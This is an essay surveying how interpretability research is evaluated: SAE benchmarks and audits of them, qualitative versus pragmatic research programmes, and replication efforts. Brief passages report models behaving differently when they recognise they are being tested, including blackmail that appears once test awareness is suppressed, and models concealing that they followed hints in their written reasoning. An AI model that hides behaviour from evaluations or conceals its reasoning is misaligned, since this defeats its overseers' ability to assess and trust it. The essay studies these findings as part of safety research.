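Designers of SAEs used to compare them mainly on how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. This can go badly wrong. In theory, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature each time, and nobody would learn anything from it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Some of these test what people want from an SAE more directly:

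- **Feature absorption** looks for unexplained gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with S might miss 5% of them because more specific features have taken over those words.
- **RAVEL** tests whether changing a few features can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that Parisians speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears when researchers remove the features most associated with gender.
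- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks that only the probe for that category suffers.

Karvonen and colleagues' main finding was that the old measure poorly predicts results on the new ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, were slightly worse at reconstruction but scored best on five of the eight measures when the number of active features was in the usual range. Their advantage at keeping concepts separate grew with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs.

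Using several indirect scores helps only if most of them are sound. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) described SAEBench, which he had co-written, as the de facto standard and audited six of its measures. He scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features he knew.

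SCR and TPP did badly, and Chanin recommends dropping both. On the artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE out of the true features, and it scored lower on SCR at the standard setting than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made an SAE worse. At its standard setting, TPP barely correlated with how closely an SAE matched the true features. The most reliable measure was a later addition to the benchmark, a probing test on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled.

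The audit also tested whether the scores can distinguish SAEs that differ only slightly, which is what designers usually need. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several others, including SCR at its standard setting, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs, so a designer who ran the benchmark once could mistake what was mostly luck for an improvement.

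The case for Matryoshka SAEs holds up fairly well after Chanin's audit. It rested partly on SCR and TPP, but the design also led on absorption, RAVEL and probing, and Chanin found that the measures broadly agree when SAEs are very different. However, Chanin could test only three kinds of measure against known features, and the tests of training and small differences between SAEs used a single language model.

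### Measures on which every method scores zero

The best methods have nearly perfect CMD scores on IOI, but the published IOI circuit fails several harder tests. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, offers an explanation for this kind of mismatch in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that the field already has ideas for much stronger measures but avoids them because of the results they give.

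One such measure starts with a written explanation of when each feature is active. Researchers use the explanation to predict the feature's activations, substitute the predictions for the real values in the model, and check whether it performs as well as before. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, these swaps should not hurt the model's performance. Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker measures to make progress.

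This weakens the incentive to use harder tests. A team might spend a year finding a circuit that passes a much harder test, and its paper would look no more impressive than an older one reporting a similar percentage on an easy test. Gao thinks the remedy is social, and that the field should value rigour much more when judging papers.

The attention heads in Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) circuit have 64 channels each, and the circuit does not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also uses a slightly harder test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over the model's whole training distribution. Wang and colleagues averaged only over the task's sentences, so the rest of the model could still supply whatever those sentences have in common. However, Gao's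 team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, and Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder.

Gao's diagnosis of the incentives is convincing, but he gives no calculations for his claim about zero scores, so readers can't tell how the scale works or whether some methods come closer than others. A measure that gives every method zero also can't help a researcher choose which of two methods to build on. Gao accepts this and describes progress as moving to stronger and stronger measures. Benchmarks could help by reporting an easier and a harder score for the same circuit, so that teams that do well on the harder one get visible credit.

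One commenter on the post doubted that the ultimate target is reachable, arguing that AI systems contain more detail than a person can hold in mind and that even approximate answers are hard to trust because some components compensate for damage. If the commenter is right, some of the zeros may reflect a standard that is impossible to meet.

### Could benchmarks hold the field back?

Once a score matters, people will find ways to raise it that do not improve their explanations. MIB's private test data protects against methods that memorise the public examples, but not against a flaw in the score itself. The score would also miss the silent backup route on new sentences. Gao responds that researchers will discover flaws and replace the measures, as any healthy field does, and that broken measures are not the bottleneck while the strongest ones remain out of reach. This response is fair for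 the strongest measures but less reassuring for SCR and TPP, which designers could use to choose between SAEs for more than a year before the audit.

Another concern is that benchmark tasks are narrow. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes circuit discovery as largely confined to a standard set of tasks, mainly because each prompt needs a well-matched counterfactual, which is laborious to write. It offers templates that turn a user's own dataset into suitable pairs. MIB's science questions are more realistic, but its 75% rule excludes tasks on which a model usually fails. The rule is reasonable, since there is little point in looking for the circuit behind an ability the model lacks. However, it means that MIB provides little evidence about how to explain failures, which many safety researchers want to do. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether every small region of the data might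 have a valid explanation while no single explanation covers all of it. If so, good scores on any number of narrow tasks would not show that the model as a whole is understood.

Another danger is settling on a standard too soon. Mueller and colleagues propose MIB as a stable standard. Stability helps because fixing the counterfactual inputs removes some of the choices that had let Miller and colleagues get very different scores for one circuit. But everyone who uses the benchmark now shares whatever bias the fixed choice introduces. Attribution patching scores higher with counterfactuals than with averages, probably in part because the test also uses counterfactuals.

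SAEBench suggests that letting others extend and test a benchmark can limit the damage from its flaws. Karvonen and colleagues designed it so that others could add measures, and adding the 113 datasets gave it a more reliable probing test than the original. They also released their code, which let Chanin test the benchmark as well as the SAEs. The designers of a new benchmark can run some of his checks themselves, for example by building a case where they know the perfect answer and confirming that this answer gets the top score.

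## The case for exploratory and qualitative research

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench carefully, but two of its eight scores turned out to be poor ways to judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some researchers see failures like this as a sign that interpretability has adopted the practices of mature sciences too early. They think the field still needs people to look closely at networks and describe what they find, and that much of the reform agenda would hinder that work.

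Olah and Jermyn's March 2024 essay, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, makes this case most fully. Though they don't oppose measurement, they want researchers to treat qualitative results as findings in their own right and to keep returning to them as a check on the numbers.

### Why measurement may come too early

Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is still at the stage where scientists make discoveries by looking. Early microscopists discovered cells this way, many decades before anyone turned the discovery into a practical method such as counting white blood cells. Scientists also saw spectral lines long before Bohr connected them to the orbits of electrons. Most interpretability researchers trained in fields that left this stage long ago, and their instincts may be wrong for a new field.

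Physicists can design an experiment to test general relativity against one rival theory of gravity because they have good reason to think the truth is on a short list of theories. Interpretability researchers have no such list, and they still argue about whether it makes sense to describe a network in terms of "features" at all. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines, who would have missed nuclear physics. Statistical tests and preregistration help researchers choose between hypotheses they already have, so they do little for a field that lacks the right one.

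This is mostly right, although fixed hypotheses can also lead to surprises, as Li and Sreedhar's failed prediction about restoring a lost rule did.

Olah and Jermyn also worry about what a single number leaves out. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. When plotted, one set is a loose cloud around a line, one is a smooth curve, one is an exact line with a stray point, and one is a vertical column with a stray point. The average faithfulness of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit likewise hid large differences between sentences. Miller and colleagues needed only the score for each sentence to see these differences, so reporting more numbers is sometimes enough to fix a misleading average.

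Olah and Jermyn most sharply criticise papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it carefully. They call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's name for work that copies the outward form of science. Error bars show how precisely researchers measured the metric, but not whether it was worth measuring. Anthropic made this mistake itself with tanh regularisation, a new penalty it tried for training SAEs. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team learned that they were misleading only when people later looked at the features.

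Later work supports this complaint more than it supports the essay's other claims. Features from networks with random weights received high automated scores, and a perfect SAE did worse than some trained ones on one of SAEBench's measures. However, Heap and colleagues and Chanin found these problems through more measurement, by running the metrics on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. The complaint is therefore a good argument for testing a metric before relying on it, but it does little to support rejecting metrics in general.

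Olah and Jermyn suggest that researchers like summary numbers, despite the risks, partly because they are convenient. A standard graph needs only one number per point, while displaying thousands of features properly takes custom interactive software. Standard graphs are also easy to defend, because people accept them as science even when the result is worthless.

### The signal of structure

Qualitative researchers still need a way to tell a discovery from a mistake. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern that neither the instrument nor any other outside source could have produced. Such a pattern must come from the thing under study, even if nobody understands it yet.

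Olah and Jermyn's main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. A flaw in a lens can blur an image or add a flare, but it can't produce rows of walled compartments. Their example from interpretability is the curve detectors in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Each of these neurons responds to curves at a particular angle, and the weights connecting them form a pattern that Olah and Jermyn consider far too orderly to be noise. They add that such order can also appear in quantitative work. When researchers plotted the performance of neural networks against their size on logarithmic scales, the points fell on very clean lines.

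Olah and Jermyn describe the signal of structure as an informal relative of statistical significance. A significance test starts from a specific hypothesis, ideally a preregistered one. With the signal of structure, the researcher notices a pattern that nobody predicted and rules out chance because the pattern is far beyond anything chance would produce. They say such a pattern is convincing even if the researcher cherry-picked it. Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had also looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out of his report.

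Cherry-picking is harmless only when chance is very unlikely to produce an equally striking pattern. If chance would produce one with probability *p* each time a researcher looks, and the researcher looks *N* times, the probability of at least one false discovery is at most *N* × *p*. If *p* is one in a trillion, the probability after a thousand looks is still at most one in a billion. But if a researcher browses an SAE with 49,152 features, and chance gives one feature in a thousand a list of examples that seem to share a theme, the researcher should expect about 49 false discoveries. People who judge patterns by eye never calculate *p*.

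The definition also requires ruling out other sources of the pattern, which is harder than ruling out chance. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which depend on both a network and an image. Some maps look beautifully structured, but most of the structure comes from the image. Olah and Jermyn say that when several things interact, researchers have to consider each as a possible source before they credit the network.

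Adebayo and colleagues had shown how badly this can go wrong in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one example, they used a popular method called Guided Backprop to make a saliency map for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. They then gave the network random weights and made another map, which was virtually indistinguishable from the first. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts a second check from the same study, in which they trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could do no better than guess, yet for most methods its map for an image of a zero looked very similar to the map from a properly trained network. Only two methods fully passed both checks.

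### A hard case: tidy features in random networks

SAE features are a more difficult case, because it is less obvious that their structure could come from something other than the network. Heap and colleagues found that random networks also have features whose most activating passages all contain the same word, such as "Tuesday", a pattern too consistent to put down to chance.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Most words and concepts are rare in any given text, so the text may already have the kind of structure that an SAE extracts, and a random network may preserve it. Or random networks may strengthen that structure, or even create it. They used toy models to show that both explanations are plausible, and left the question open. When they replaced the words with noise as a control, the scores were near chance, which suggests that the text matters a great deal.

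The text therefore plays the same role here as the image in a saliency map. Olah and Jermyn's rule is that researchers must rule out every other source of structure before attributing it to the network, so applying the rule strictly would have led to the right conclusion. But the rule works only if researchers think of every source, and many people who looked at tidy lists of SAE examples did not think of this one. Running the same analysis on a random network reveals such a source even if nobody has thought of it. A null model therefore complements the signal of structure by helping researchers apply it properly.

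This case also provides some of the best evidence for qualitative research. Heap and colleagues had noticed informally that many SAE features respond to only one word or a handful, and they turned this observation into a measure. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word *i*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose through the layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Olah and Jermyn think metrics should develop this way, with qualitative observation before measurement.

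Even so, entropy isn't a reliable measure of meaning. It was consistently high in the network that received noise instead of words, even though that network's features meant nothing. Heap and colleagues claim only that entropy captures something the usual scores miss.

The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger than the evidence for SAE features. The pattern is in the weights, which are the same for every image, so the input can't be its source. The remaining possible sources are the network's architecture and the way the researchers chose and arranged the neurons. Comparing the weights with those of an untrained copy would test both.

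Olah and Jermyn say that people could argue over how to interpret the pattern in the weights, but that something is clearly there. This conclusion is modest and fair. Most interpretability papers go further and claim, for example, that a neuron detects curves or that a feature represents refusal. A striking picture isn't enough to establish such a claim. To defend the label, a researcher has to predict how the component will behave on inputs that nobody used to choose the label.

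### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda leads, announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to choose problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and to measure their progress on "proxy tasks", which are concrete tasks they can try on today's models in place of a goal they can't test yet.

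The team's main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of bad behaviour on the usual alignment tests had dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team there subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them.

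The DeepMind team also criticizes its own record. It spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, that he had not learned much in the first half of that year. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a slightly better one meant. Olah and Jermyn make the same complaint about unvalidated metrics, but they responded by calling for closer inspection, while the DeepMind team looked for tasks with a clear measure of success.

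The pragmatic programme still allows research driven by curiosity. A researcher can start in a promising area, such as how models reason or why they deceive, and follow whatever seems interesting for a fixed period. Google DeepMind's team aims for two weeks and advises against extending the period more than once. At the end, the researcher looks for a task that would show whether the insight is real, and moves on if there isn't one. The task can be as simple as testing a prediction about an intervention's effect, but the effect should matter outside interpretability. For example, "Steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than a display that suggests a feature represents awareness of being tested.

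One project compared a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, with the base model it came from. The researchers measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each word, and found big differences mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When they supplied the "Wait", the base model could reconsider its work fairly well. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

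In another project, researchers studying hallucinations came across SAE features that seemed to show whether a model had information about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about names it had no information on, or answer "I don't know" to easy questions.

In both cases, the researchers chose the test after they had the insight, which the DeepMind team explicitly allows. But researchers who choose a task afterwards have a good chance of finding one that works. The team admits that there are many ways to find a direction that disrupts a model's "I don't know", but considers the hallucination result more impressive because the researchers had found the features without searching for anything related to refusing. That is a good reason, and trying the same intervention with random features would help readers judge its strength. Researchers who choose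 a task late can still write down the result they expect before they run it.

The two-week limit is harder to defend. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. One project he supervised began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and the researchers explored it for a month or two without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to that character. They turned this finding into tasks, such as making a model harder to jailbreak, only afterwards. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with a task. It attributes the success of Lindsey's group to excellent judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that many readers have the same advantages. That may be true,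 but it makes the two-week limit only a rule of thumb for people with less experience or access.

### Bau's defence of curiosity

Organisers of a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, for his opinion of the pragmatic programme. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied with the history of Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were already doing enormously valuable pragmatic work by making spectacles that let people with poor sight keep reading. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He used it to show the Venetian senators ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then, with no such practical purpose, he pointed the telescope at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter.

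Bau thinks AI has brought about a similar moment. For the first time, people can examine a second example of intelligence, and they can take this one apart. He divides interpretability into three aims: catching deceptive models, expanding what humans understand, and finding out what it means to think. The pragmatic programme mostly serves the first. Bau considers the second the most important, but he had come to defend the third, and he wants researchers to pursue it even if they see no practical reason to.

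A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, because he had spent years on the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the post, adding that he didn't mean to recommend idle musing.

The story also supports the reformers, because the senators could wait a few hours and see for themselves that the ships were real. Whatever Galileo intended, this showed that the telescope gave true images of distant things before he used it to make claims that nobody could check up close. Interpretability researchers do a similar check when they test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know.

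A commenter on the DeepMind post made Bau's point more strongly, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Asking researchers for a plan to produce useful results within ten years may therefore steer them away from the best work.

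Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Both claims can be true, since a few breakthroughs could matter more than everything else combined. The DeepMind team says in an appendix that the objection might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy basic science. Nobody seems to have counted how many do, and the team admits it finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on full reverse-engineering, a related question.

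### Two kinds of test, and two kinds of objection

Bau and the commenter have a different objection from Olah and Jermyn. Bau doesn't want researchers to have to show that their work is useful. Nothing in his post suggests that they should be excused from showing that it is true, and Galileo's moons would not have been a discovery if they had been flaws in the glass. Nanda also separates the two requirements. He wants objective tasks because it is easy to fool oneself, and he wants those tasks to resemble important problems because a true insight may still be worthless.

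| Objection | What it counts against | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. | Asking for a practical use before the work or soon after it | Null models, error bars and replication |
| Simple methods that ignore a model's internals often win on practical tasks. | Using those tasks to decide how much a method helps people understand the model | Comparisons with simple methods when the claim is that a method is useful |
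| Nobody knows which hypotheses to test. | Requiring a registered hypothesis at the start | Testing a hypothesis on new data once somebody has one |
| The metric may not track the property. | Every test that relies on the metric, statistical or practical | Trying the metric on cases where the answer is known |

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post critical of the DeepMind programme, makes the second of these objections. It argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, and their results are then compared with those of simpler methods that don't. Projects survive if they beat the simpler methods, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. In theory a field could judge projects on both understanding and practical results, but the post predicts that practical results would crowd out understanding. This is a reasonable fear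 about funding and careers, but it is no reason to skip a comparison with a random network, which makes a project no less useful and protects the understanding the post wants to defend.

A practical success can't replace a statistical test either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a usefulness benchmark without a null model or a measure of uncertainty can still produce false discoveries. Suppose steering with an "honesty" direction raises a model's score on a truthfulness test from 60 to 65. If random directions of the same length also raise it to about 65, the "honesty" label doesn't explain the gain.

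The Sonnet 4.5 result raises a concern besides chance. The direction that Lindsey's team subtracted might contain something related to bad behaviour as well as to tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. Several other directions also stopped the model from saying that it was being tested, yet did not lead to blackmail. So even in the programme's favourite example, researchers had a useful intervention but had not settled why it worked.

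### Is the field still too young?

Olah and Jermyn's argument depends on interpretability being at an early stage. People often call this stage "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn for a field that doesn't yet have a paradigm, meaning a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. In *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a July 2024 post, Daniel Tan cites Kuhn's view that research at this stage amounts to gathering facts more or less at random.

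Lee Sharkey, who led the paper *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, disagrees. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and early neural network research. Neuroscientists already thought that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. They already looked for the inputs that most excite a neuron, and they disabled parts of the brain by cooling or burning them. They found a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later found an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

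Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied single neurons, until it became clear that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the second, which began in 2022, they tried to solve this problem with SAEs. Sharkey thinks the second wave entered a crisis in 2025, when Smith and colleagues published their disappointing results on detecting harmful requests. He lists the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature among the problems it has left unsolved.

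Sharkey calls his argument vague and partly subjective, and accepts that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. One reader with a background in neuroscience was unconvinced, pointing out that switching a part off to see what happens is the most basic experiment in almost any science, so it is weak evidence of a special inheritance. Another asked whether deciding if the field is pre-paradigmatic would change what anyone should do, and Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure it would.

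Whether the field borrowed its methods from neighbours matters somewhat to the reform debate, because if it did, it can also learn from them how those methods fail. A third reader complained that the field had been slow to do this, and that mechanistic interpretability kept repeating mistakes that researchers in explainable AI had already discussed at length. However, Sharkey, Olah and Jermyn agree that the central concept of a feature is unsettled, and it is hard to write strict rules for testing features without a settled definition.

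Maturity is better judged claim by claim than for the field as a whole. Researchers don't need a theory of features to test whether a second mention of Mary makes GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. A claim that an SAE has found all the features in a layer is much less mature, because people disagree about what would make it true.

Lan and colleagues, who want community guidelines for auditing interpretability research, accept much of the case for exploration. They say it was good for the field to begin in a free-form way, and they aren't criticising how it works now. But they think that after years of successful research, people know enough to start setting standards. They answer the objection that techniques change too quickly by arguing that general approaches such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, just as good programming habits have outlived many programming tools.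 They answer the objection that it is too early by arguing that first drafts would at least show where people disagree, and that the field may become too large and varied to organise if researchers wait.

They assert that enough is now known, but the evidence is mixed. Researchers still disagree about how to disable a component when they test a circuit, so a rule that fixed one method would be premature. A rule could already require comparison with a random network, because people with quite different ideas about features can all run that test and learn from it. Lan and colleagues want their guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, which fits this distinction well. One of their draft warnings is stricter and treats any claim that relies on visual appeal as insufficient unless it comes with randomisation checks. Hooke's observation of cells would fail that standard as written, but the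 standard addresses a real problem, since SAE features and saliency maps can look meaningful even when the network is random.

### When exploration ends, and who has to say so

The dead salmon paper exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework, but treats it only as a source of ideas for later tests. This is less than Olah and Jermyn ask for, because they believe that a striking enough observation can establish a fact without a formal test. The disagreement is narrower if researchers separate the claim that a pattern exists from the claim about what it means. An observation can sometimes prove that the pattern exists, but its meaning is still a hypothesis, as the reformers say.

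It is less clear when exploration is over. The claim a paper makes is a better dividing line than a deadline or the result's first practical use. Once a paper states as a fact that a model uses a certain mechanism, readers will treat that as a tested conclusion, even if the work was meant to be exploratory. The DeepMind team's deadline limits how long people spend on an idea, not what they may say about it in a paper. And by the time somebody wants to rely on the result, for example in a hospital or a report to a regulator, other researchers may have built on it for years.

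Someone also has to tell readers which claims are exploratory. Reviewers usually can't tell from a finished paper, and authors have an incentive to be vague. They can call the work exploratory when a reviewer asks for a null model but still write a confident abstract. Labelling whole papers wouldn't help much, since many, including the one on the IOI circuit, contain both exploratory and confirmatory work.

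A sensible default would be to treat every claim as exploratory unless the authors show otherwise. Researchers who only want to report something interesting would then have no extra work. Those who want credit for a successful prediction would have to show that they made it before they saw the result, most easily with a dated plan.

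## Replication, checklists and other ways to enforce standards

Standards work only if people apply them, but authors gain little by volunteering for stricter tests, and reviewers have limited time. Reformers have therefore looked for ways to make researchers follow better practices, or at least to find out when they haven't. The main proposals are public review that continues after publication, conference checklists, and teams that repeat published experiments.

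### Two accounts of the same small network

Lan and colleagues argue for new forms of review, and their leading example is a dispute about networks that learn group operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of reversible actions that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. A network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single one that has the same effect as doing both.

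In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks multiply matrices. A grid of zeros and ones can represent any rearrangement, with a 1 in row 5, column 3 if the card in position 3 moves to position 5. Multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined rearrangement. The matrices in their account are more abstract but combine in the same way. The network then outputs the answer that best fits the product.

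In 2024 Stander, Yu and colleagues described a different algorithm in networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects. In their account, neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the object in position 3 to position 5. If one rearrangement moves an object from position 3 to position 5 and the next moves it from 5 to 1, the combination moves it from 3 to 1, and enough facts like this identify the combined rearrangement.

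These accounts are hard to tell apart because one entry in the grid shows whether the card in position 3 moves to position 5. A neuron that tracks the class will therefore also seem to encode part of a matrix.

Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed and used it to partly reconcile the two accounts. They also set a harder test for explanations, by trying to turn them into proofs that the network must reach a certain accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

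The case shows that peer review can pass two conflicting explanations, but it is weak support for a new review system. Rerunning either team's code would probably have confirmed that team's results. Stander and colleagues discussed the conflict in their paper, so it could be discovered without a platform. Progress required new research with a stricter test, and a platform could at most have prompted someone to start it sooner.

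### Review that never closes

Lan and colleagues want a site where researchers can question any part of a paper at any time, down to a single plot. People could also post work too small for a paper, such as an extra control, and others could continue it. One of their examples is a LessWrong comment about the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, with a result that someone who read only the IOI paper would miss. A researcher retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, one of the stricter measures that Gao describes, and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference.

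The site would have a page for each proposed guideline, where users would argue for or against it and link to experiments. Professional auditors could then pick rules from these pages and see when the evidence changed. Lan and colleagues illustrate such an audit with an invented study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results with new prompts and random seeds, but then notice that the study scored each component only by how much it raised the probability of the word "urgent".

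Suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.4 to 0.5 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3, while lowering the probability of irrelevant words. This would count as a success in the study, even though "urgent" has gone from 2 times as likely as "non-urgent" to 1.67 times as likely, which means the model now distinguishes the two less clearly. The auditors in the example reject the study for this reason.

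Replication would miss this flaw. The example also shows how a guideline can impose an answer to an open question, since the auditors prefer to measure the logit difference, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues had criticised in the dispute over dormant routes.

The last part of the proposal is a record of what each claim depends on. Many causal-abstraction results, for example, assume that networks store information linearly. If strong evidence appeared against that assumption, the system would mark results that rely on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. AI tools would help trace these dependencies and people would check them, but the record could cover only the assumptions that someone had entered.

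All of this needs many active users, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge they do not yet have. They hope to attract researchers by offering them public portfolios of their reviews and credit for small contributions, like the credit programmers get on GitHub. Those incentives would work only if employers and hiring committees came to value the portfolios.

### What a checklist can require

Conferences have more power than a website, because researchers need them to accept their papers. NeurIPS requires authors to submit a completed checklist and rejects papers without one before review. One question asks whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors who answer "yes" should have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. The guidance also asks them to state:

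- which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the random starting weights or the split between training and test data;
- how they calculated them, and under what assumptions;
- whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error.

Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they give a good reason, such as needing too much computation. They must disclose what they did, but the checklist sets no minimum standard of evidence. Some conferences let readers see the answers. The public record of Lan and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026, includes a checklist file.

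A truthful "yes" on a checklist can still provide almost no support for an interpretability claim. An error bar for the IOI circuit's faithfulness, calculated over many thousands of sentences, would be correct and very narrow, but it would leave out the much larger effect of the analyst's choices that Miller and colleagues found. The question about significance also doesn't require a comparison with an untrained model, so a probe that works equally well on one could pass.

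Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a study "a false sense of rigor", and they want guidelines to be one consideration among many. The danger is greatest when a question is so general that every author can give the same answer. More specific questions, such as "What did the same analysis find in a network with random weights?", would give reviewers something definite to check, even if some authors answered them badly. The disclosure rule that Lin and Liu propose for causal claims could also become a checklist question.

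### Second Look Research

Replication tests whether other people can get the same result, while a checklist relies on what authors report. In *zroe1's Shortform*, Zephaniah Roe complained that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. Roe called one popular paper "mostly false" and said its statistics were good only because of a very specific evaluation setup. Roe declined to name the paper, so nobody else could check the accusation. Roe estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year.

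Roe later helped supervise a fellowship that Second Look Research ran in the summer of 2026 to replicate AI safety experiments. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, a post about the programme, suggests that the original estimate was optimistic. The fellows found that some code was missing and that some settings differed from those in the papers. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering. But once a replication works, repeating it on a new model costs between nothing and about $5,000.

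The fellowship's clearest contribution to interpretability concerns a claim by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), that Claude models can control their internal states to some extent. In the experiment, the researcher asks a model to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "mirrors", then measures how closely the model's activations line up with a direction that represents the word.

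*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated this on 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Lindsey's layer-by-layer results used zero as the baseline for the alignment, but the replication used a stricter one, the range for completely unrelated words. In all 14 models, the instruction to think about the word raised the alignment above that range.

The replication therefore reproduced the measurement but changed what it seems to mean. A title about "introspective awareness" suggests a sophisticated ability, but the effect appeared even in a model with 270 million parameters, with no clear trend by size. The replicators suspect a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks the words of the sentence as deserving attention. They have not tested this, and they had few models from each family. Even so, their results give good reason to doubt that the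 experiment alone is evidence of self-awareness.

Another result from the fellowship concerns models' written reasoning rather than their internal activations. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* tested 11 models from six families and confirmed an earlier finding that models often follow a simple hint to a test question's answer without admitting it, but rarely do so when using the hint requires real computation. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* then examined how this behaviour develops during the training of one open model.

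These findings are useful, but a few replications can't show what share of interpretability papers would replicate. The organisers choose influential papers and questions they find important, so their success rate would not be representative even if they published every attempt.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate one of the field's best-known results, independently of the fellowship. In 2024 Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had steered the model with them. The replication used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and publicly available SAEs.

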